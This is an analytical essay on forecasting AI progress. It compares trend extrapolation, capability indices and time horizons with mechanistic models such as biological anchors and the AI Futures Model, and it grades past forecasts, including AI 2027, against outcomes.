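Even if nobody tested the old model on B or the new model on A, Epoch AI can compare them through the middle model, which took both tests. If A has a difficulty of 0, the middle model's 88% on A gives it a capability of 2. Its 27% on B puts B's difficulty one unit above that capability, at 3. The new model's 73% on B puts its capability one unit above B's difficulty, at 4.

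The chain can continue as long as someone keeps producing harder benchmarks and enough models take both the old and the new ones. Errors can also carry along it. Suppose the middle model had seen some of the answers to A and would otherwise have scored 73%. Its true capability would then be 1, B's true difficulty 2 and the new model's true capability 3. The leak adds a full unit to the new model's score, even though it never took A. Using dozens of overlapping benchmarks reduces the effect of a leak in any one, but doesn't help with a flaw that most of them share. If nearly all benchmarks have answers that a program can check, the index will mostly measure progress on that kind of work. That may be partly why the two models at the top of the index still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

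The index also has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much. In the example, one could replace the capabilities 0, 2 and 4 with their exponentials (about 1, 7 and 55) and adjust the formula to match without changing any predicted score. But if developers had released the three models a year apart, the first scale would show steady progress and the second would show rapid acceleration. The index alone therefore can't show whether AI progress is speeding up.

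Time horizons avoid part of this problem, because an hour of work means something outside the test. Some forecasters therefore convert the index into hours. They take models that have both an index score and a measured horizon, fit a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon, and use it to estimate horizons for newer models. This extends METR's series past the point where its tasks ran out, but the estimates are reliable only if the old relationship still holds there.

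In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their own employees gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted estimates were 33 times the horizon seen at OpenAI and 41 times the one seen at Google. Faisal gives the real-world horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

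Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach an 80% success rate overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, the 94% horizon is a tenth of the 80% horizon, so the impossible tasks alone would make the measured 80% horizon ten times shorter.

But a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by about the same factor each time, as long as the slope of the curve didn't change. It wouldn't explain why, as Faisal reports from Naam's analysis, the gap between the estimates and the real-world figures has roughly tripled since June. The gap's growth is better evidence than its size that horizons have been rising faster on test tasks than on real work, though a few months of data from two companies can't show whether this will last.

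## Forecasts built from the causes of progress

Nobody can fit a curve to an ability that no model has shown yet. A forecaster can still estimate what that ability would require, such as a certain amount of compute, and when developers will meet that requirement. This kind of mechanistic forecast can also account for coming changes that past data don't reflect, such as a chip shortage. But the forecaster has to identify the right causes and quantify each one, and a single bad estimate can make the forecast wrong.

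### Judging future AI by present AI

Ege Erdil argued for this approach in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in March 2025. He thinks that extrapolation is often the better guide for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but that reasoning from first principles is much better for tasks it can't do or does very badly. He also expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't do yet.

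Erdil gives several examples of people who relied too much on the AI of their day:

- Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in 2013 that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks without anyone writing, or even understanding, the rules.
- From 2012 to 2019 the leading systems learned from labelled examples to make predictions, and it became popular in economics to describe AI systems as "prediction machines". Then came models that write text and generate images.
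- In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It doesn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.
- In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years.

Acemoglu's estimate starts from the share of tasks that language models could affect, which is about 20% measured by wages. Automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. On these, AI saves 30% of labour costs. Labour is half of total costs, so total costs fall by 15% and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives an overall productivity gain of 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better versions of the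 language models of 2024. But if AI could do 60% of tasks within the decade and automation were profitable for 80% of those, the same formula would give about 8%.

These examples don't fully support Erdil's argument. Frey and Osborne based their forecast on a theory of what makes automation possible rather than on a fitted curve, so it was a mechanistic forecast with the wrong mechanism. Acemoglu's forecast still has years to run. All four forecasts assume that future AI will resemble present AI, and a forecaster can make that mistake with either method.

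### The brain as proof of what is possible

For tasks that people can do and AI can't, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that a certain set of resources is enough:

1. about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run;
2. about 10²⁴ operations to train, since a person lives for roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30;
3. a learning algorithm that takes up much less than 100 megabytes, because it has to fit in the genome, and that evolution found with much less than 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit that comes from thermodynamics;
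4. as much training data as a person takes in during a lifetime.

Developers already have the first, second and fourth of these for most tasks, so Erdil concludes that they lack the algorithm. He doesn't know how much compute it will take to find one that beats the brain. He therefore assumes that the amount is log-uniformly distributed between what developers have used so far and 10⁴⁵ operations, which makes them equally likely to find the algorithm during each tenfold increase in that range.

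He puts total spending so far at somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and expects it to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. From 10³⁰, there are 15 tenfold increases left before 10⁴⁵, and developers will make three of them, so the chance of success is

3/15 = 20%

Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute for training and inference.

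The thousandfold growth is plausible. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth of the largest training runs, it would take about four and a half years. The result depends much more on the assumed distribution:

| Assumption | Chance of success within three tenfold increases |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ | 20% |
| Log-uniform from 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁵ | 16% |
| Log-uniform from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ | 30% |
| 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵, with probability falling steadily to zero | 36% |
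| 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵, with probability rising steadily from zero | 4% |

Forecasters know a little about which order of magnitude is right, so a log-uniform distribution, which assumes they know nothing about it, doesn't quite suit them. The upper limit is the most that evolution could have used, and evolution was a blind search, while researchers can work out why an idea failed. Both facts favour the lower part of the range, so 36% seems easier to defend than 4%.

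Under this assumption, failure oddly raises the estimated chance of later success. If developers make the three tenfold increases and fail, the chance of success in the next three rises from 20% to 3/12, or 25%, because the calculation assumes that enough searching will work. The calculation also leaves out what models can do. It would have given the same 20% if the best models of 2025 had been much weaker, as long as developers had used the same amount of compute.

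Erdil's reasoning about the order in which abilities will arrive has held up better. Sight and movement evolved over a very long time and scientific reasoning over a very short one, so people probably have less efficient algorithms for science. He therefore expected AI to do well at science relatively early. In a 2023 study, Eloundou and colleagues had instead expected tasks that need scientific skills to be harder to automate. AI systems have since resolved open problems in mathematics, which fits Erdil's view.

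### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this type is the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, six years before her time-horizon forecast. An anchor is a starting point for predictions about future AI, and Cotra took hers from biology. The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and explains how it worked:

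1. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. She made five guesses and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The highest was 10⁴⁵ operations, an estimate of all the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms.
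2. She projected effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The starting point was GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations.
3. She calculated when effective compute would reach the requirement. The median was in the early 2050s.

Much of this has held up. AI did improve mainly through larger and more efficient training runs, and Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of compute fairly well. But a date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared actual growth rates with those in Cotra's model and in a later version by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They had assumed algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became 3 times as efficient.

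A simplified version of the model shows how much each error mattered. Suppose human-level AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of GPT-3:

| Growth rates | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Actual compute, forecast algorithms | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Forecast compute, actual algorithms | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both actual | 10.7 times | 12 |

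Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten excess years. The biological part of the model attracted most of the criticism but matters less. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by less than two years at the slowest of these growth rates and by about one year at the fastest.

### How the estimate of algorithmic progress went wrong

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition models by Hernandez and Brown. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. It halved every 16 months, equivalent to a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers had been able to optimise directly for a simple benchmark, but couldn't do so for human-level AI, which didn't exist yet.

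This adjustment was a sensible use of the idea behind Goodhart's law, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between tasks. Matching a 2012 network had become an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room to improve. But leaving out the adjustment wouldn't have fixed the forecast, because the simplified model still takes 18 years at the unadjusted rate of 1.7.

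Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time and argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, objected that Cotra used single values for uncertain growth rates, which made the model overconfident. The model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as today's median forecast. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have made early dates look more likely, even with the wrong midpoint.

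David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, raised a different problem. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, despite large differences in the algorithms.

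The error may also have come from something other than the parameters. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had partly fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had almost no other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The commenter replied that in 2022, when Cotra moved her own forecast to 2040, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't settle this, but a model with many uncertain inputs lets a forecaster reach whatever date seems reasonable, even unintentionally.

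### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason to trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, but nobody could have predicted the date by estimating how much energy a bird uses. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first. He therefore expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would work quickly or because something would replace it.

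Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to predict shorter timelines, but that the new approach he expected hasn't appeared. He thinks the reasoning models of 2024 changed the trend too little to qualify. That seems fair, but it leaves out a point in Yudkowsky's favour. Cotra's forecast failed on algorithmic progress, which in her model covers every new idea, large or small. Yudkowsky was wrong to expect one big discovery, but many smaller ones turned out to have a similar effect on the date.

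Crox found that Davidson's version of the model predicts human-level AI in 2030 when its growth rates are corrected. The model's structure can therefore produce a date that looks plausible today. But Crox chose the corrections after seeing what had happened, so the result isn't an independent success.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

The number that spoiled Cotra's forecast is still hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models on a single capability scale, assumes that capability depends on training compute F as follows:

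capability = k ln F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms, and k for how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models and got an average of 0.168. Each generation used one training recipe at several sizes. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

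The best models improved by 0.55 units a year overall, so algorithms supplied slightly more than half of the improvement and compute the rest. But the sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold based on LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold based on LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the simplified version of Cotra's model gives a forecast of about ten years with the fourfold gain and six and a half with the twentyfold one.

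The methods behind algorithmic progress also change over time, as they did when developers turned to reinforcement learning around 2024. A forecaster who extended the capability scale's trend in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. A forecaster who reasoned from causes could have made the same mistake by treating pretraining as the only cause that mattered.

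By late 2026 the balance had moved further towards algorithms. On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that many took far fewer, as 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

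A forecaster who assumed that each new Claude model came from a much larger training run would have overestimated the role of compute. But a shortage of chips could still slow AI down, partly by slowing algorithmic progress. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

### The AI Futures Model

Cotra's 2020 model assumed that algorithms improve at a pace that doesn't depend on AI. But if AI does part of the research, better AI leads to better algorithms, which lead to better AI. Davidson added this feedback to biological anchors in 2023, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. The feedback is also central to the AI Futures Model, maintained by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, who are known for the scenario AI 2027.

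Their model simulates growth in effective compute, including the speed-up from automating research. To forecast a date, it needs an estimate of how much effective compute certain milestones require. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Until August 2026, the forecasters set this requirement using METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-success horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

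The second change shows the weakness of this approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admits that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially the horizon will grow as effective compute increases, and these disagreements can lead to vastly different forecast dates.

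They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It is closer to the target, since an Automated Coder is by definition an AI that speeds up coding enormously. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo assumes that the current uplift is 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

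log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and leads to May 2028. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following dates:

| Changed assumption | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |

The current uplift matters most here, and the evidence on it conflicts. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this range is too low because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part.

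Employees' reported uplift from AI rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. They probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they always inflate the excess by the same factor, its doubling time is still correct. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because one model at the end of the period was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

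The forecasters tried revenue as a third way of setting the requirement, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this somewhat encouraging, but it is weak confirmation because the same people chose the inputs and ran them through the same model. In August, their overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

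### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Less than three months later, all of them moved their forecasts because of one METR report. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's score on its own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

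If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November below 4%. Others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and notes that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

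The forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher changed most. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Simple extrapolations of research ability, self-reported uplift and the share of automated tasks gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

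They also filtered their model's simulated histories, keeping only those in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date among these was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later, because this excluded many histories with very fast growth.

Filtering treats the 1.7 as a fact, but METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3. Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a prior probability of 4%, and thinks METR would report a figure like this 50% of the time if the speed-up is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is real rises to

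0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

That is a large increase, but still far from certainty. The calculation is too cautious in one respect, because it relies on the model's 4% being correct, and a surprise of this size is also evidence that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Their new dates are a reasonable response to several pieces of evidence, while the February 2027 date depends on a small and unusual part of the original model.

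### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double total growth. The multiple is (1 + s)/s, where s is the share of growth that normally comes from algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that s is 0.54, which gives a multiple of about 2.9, within Cotra's range.

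Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so the labour speed-up has to be about 2.9², or 8. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty, then raises her best guess to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The required speed-up is lower if algorithms supply more of the growth, as Kaplan's statement suggests. If their share, s, is 0.8, it is about 5 before the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

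Once AI does all the research, each improvement in algorithms adds research effort. Whether this feedback keeps accelerating progress depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, the added effort produces the next improvement faster, and progress accelerates even with fixed hardware. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find too quickly for the added effort to make up the difference, and progress slows.

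Past growth in compute can make r look too high because some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with last year's algorithms, so the new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient. At last year's scale of 10²⁵ operations, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson considers a correction of this size small, but if research inputs grew 2.8-fold over the same year, the correction would lower r from 1.16 to 0.88, enough to reverse the prediction.

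There is also a competing explanation for the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, by about the same amount. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's did. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times.

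Adding companies' figures together can also show an acceleration that no single company experienced. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if each company's growth rate stays the same.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson partly answers people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If research labour didn't increase much, the same effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would strengthen a different part of the feedback loop. This answer holds only if the higher productivity lasts, but switching to reinforcement learning may be a one-time gain for a company.

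METR may have evidence that rules out nostalgebraist's explanation, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. The two explanations imply different trends. If reinforcement learning caused a single break, Anthropic's index should continue along a steeper straight line. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the line should keep bending upwards as models improve, at least until compute for experiments runs short. A year of data isn't enough to distinguish a new straight line from the start of a curve.

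## How past forecasts turned out

Most AI forecasters mix methods, and few write down exactly how they reached a number. Still, some published forecasts clearly extend a trend, many rest on expert judgement, and a few list causes. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

### The benchmark contest of 2021

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks, for the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, competing for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. They could use any method they liked. The first results came a year later:

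| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes to the images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the range that forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them (their 90% credible interval). They had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025. Even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought most people would get fewer than half of the problems right. Only the ability to withstand adversarial changes improved more slowly than forecast.

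The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and the platform limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, and that forecast had no such limit. The group gave about a 75% chance that the highest score on MATH would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

Forecasters could not have predicted MATH scores accurately by extending their trend, because the benchmark was new and few models had scores on it. One reader suggested looking at how scores on new benchmarks usually change. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That comparison would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH, even without a theory of how models learn mathematics.

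Whether the MATH forecast was too low or too high also depended on a single day. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high a day earlier.

### A forecast with its reasons

In July 2022 Steinhardt publicly forecast the record scores on MATH and MMLU for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of the MATH forecast and the 66th of the MMLU forecast, both close to the middle.

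Steinhardt looked at overall trends and also listed possible causes of improvement, such as larger models, more training on mathematical text and improved written reasoning. These seemed likely to add about 14 points on the MATH benchmark. The actual gain was 18 points, and much of it came from causes on the list. Steinhardt attributes about 8 points to training the model on step-by-step solutions.

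The list had two faults, though. Steinhardt forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and didn't consider that the next record-holder might use less mathematical text than Minerva. The next record-holder used 1.5 billion tokens of it, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. These mistakes pushed the forecast in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out.

This is one of the few successful AI forecasts with a published causal argument, but it covered only two tests over one year. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated the MMLU score. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

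### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the 38 questions with known answers. Here are the average probabilities the participants gave to what actually happened in AI:

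| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Their low forecasts of spending may be one reason. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, they expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. At 11%, their starting figure of $35 million grows to only $53 million in four years. For training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year on such budgets, the price of computing would have had to fall by about three-quarters every year, much faster than it did.

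The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either one. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but even that didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

This result is weaker support for trend extrapolation in AI than it may seem. The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, and the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The participants also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Raising every forecast of technical progress would therefore have made some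 of them worse.

### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
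| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those in the earlier contests. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where instead of extending the existing trend, some respondents argued that the tasks were hard. The forecasters did extend a trend for revenue, but they usually assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. They also started from a revenue figure that was several months old.

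SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in the table where the respondents' forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the gap between the forecast and the actual score, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit put it at at least 16%, so the respondents may have been roughly right about programming ability but wrong about the benchmark.

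Forecasts from people who expected human-level AI after 2030 were about as accurate as those from people who expected it sooner. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow benchmark progress, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of what AI still lacks.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checks eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Some of the forecasts he reports were far too low:

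| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
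| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, who were asked about unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In two of his formal panel forecasts, the outcome fell outside his interval, both times because progress was faster than he predicted. He correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

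Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. On a sigmoid, a rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, which is much closer to the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20% than to the 0.20 added by a rise from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who sees a score double from 2% to 4% should therefore expect something closer to another doubling than to another two-point gain.

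Even with the right type of curve, a forecast depends on which data points the forecaster chooses. The record score on FrontierMath was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened, 24% a little later, after OpenAI announced o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A sigmoid through 2% and 40.7% gives 96% a year later, close to what happened. One through 24% and 40.7% gives only 60%, even though the two starting points come from about the same time.

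Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, it would have been reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen. "A little" understates the error at the upper end of that range, which is three times as long as they predicted. The date for their boldest forecast is only now arriving. Redwood Research quotes a March 2025 document in which Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

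The scorecard's results also depend on which questions it includes. Most of the large errors concern revenue or mathematics and programming, the two fields best suited to reinforcement learning. The whole period also falls within the faster trend that began around 2024, so a forecaster who had assumed that trend would continue would score well on nearly every question.

### How AI 2027 graded itself

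The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, combines trends with a causal story in which AI automates coding and then speeds up its own development until it reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on its dated numerical predictions was roughly 65% as fast as forecast. By July, more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. According to Todd, the August update by Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

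The average combines quite different results:

- SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, instead of the predicted 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The speed-up of AI research was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start.
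- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

The grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They led with the lower figures because they thought those were more informative, and they deserve credit for this since they were grading their own work.

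A slower pace delays later events more than earlier ones. The scenario came out 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods grow to 32 and 51 months, which moves the dates to December 2027 and July 2029. At 75%, the dates are August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't treat this conversion as their forecast because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which would push the dates back further. The scenario described the course of events they considered most likely, but their median dates were later.

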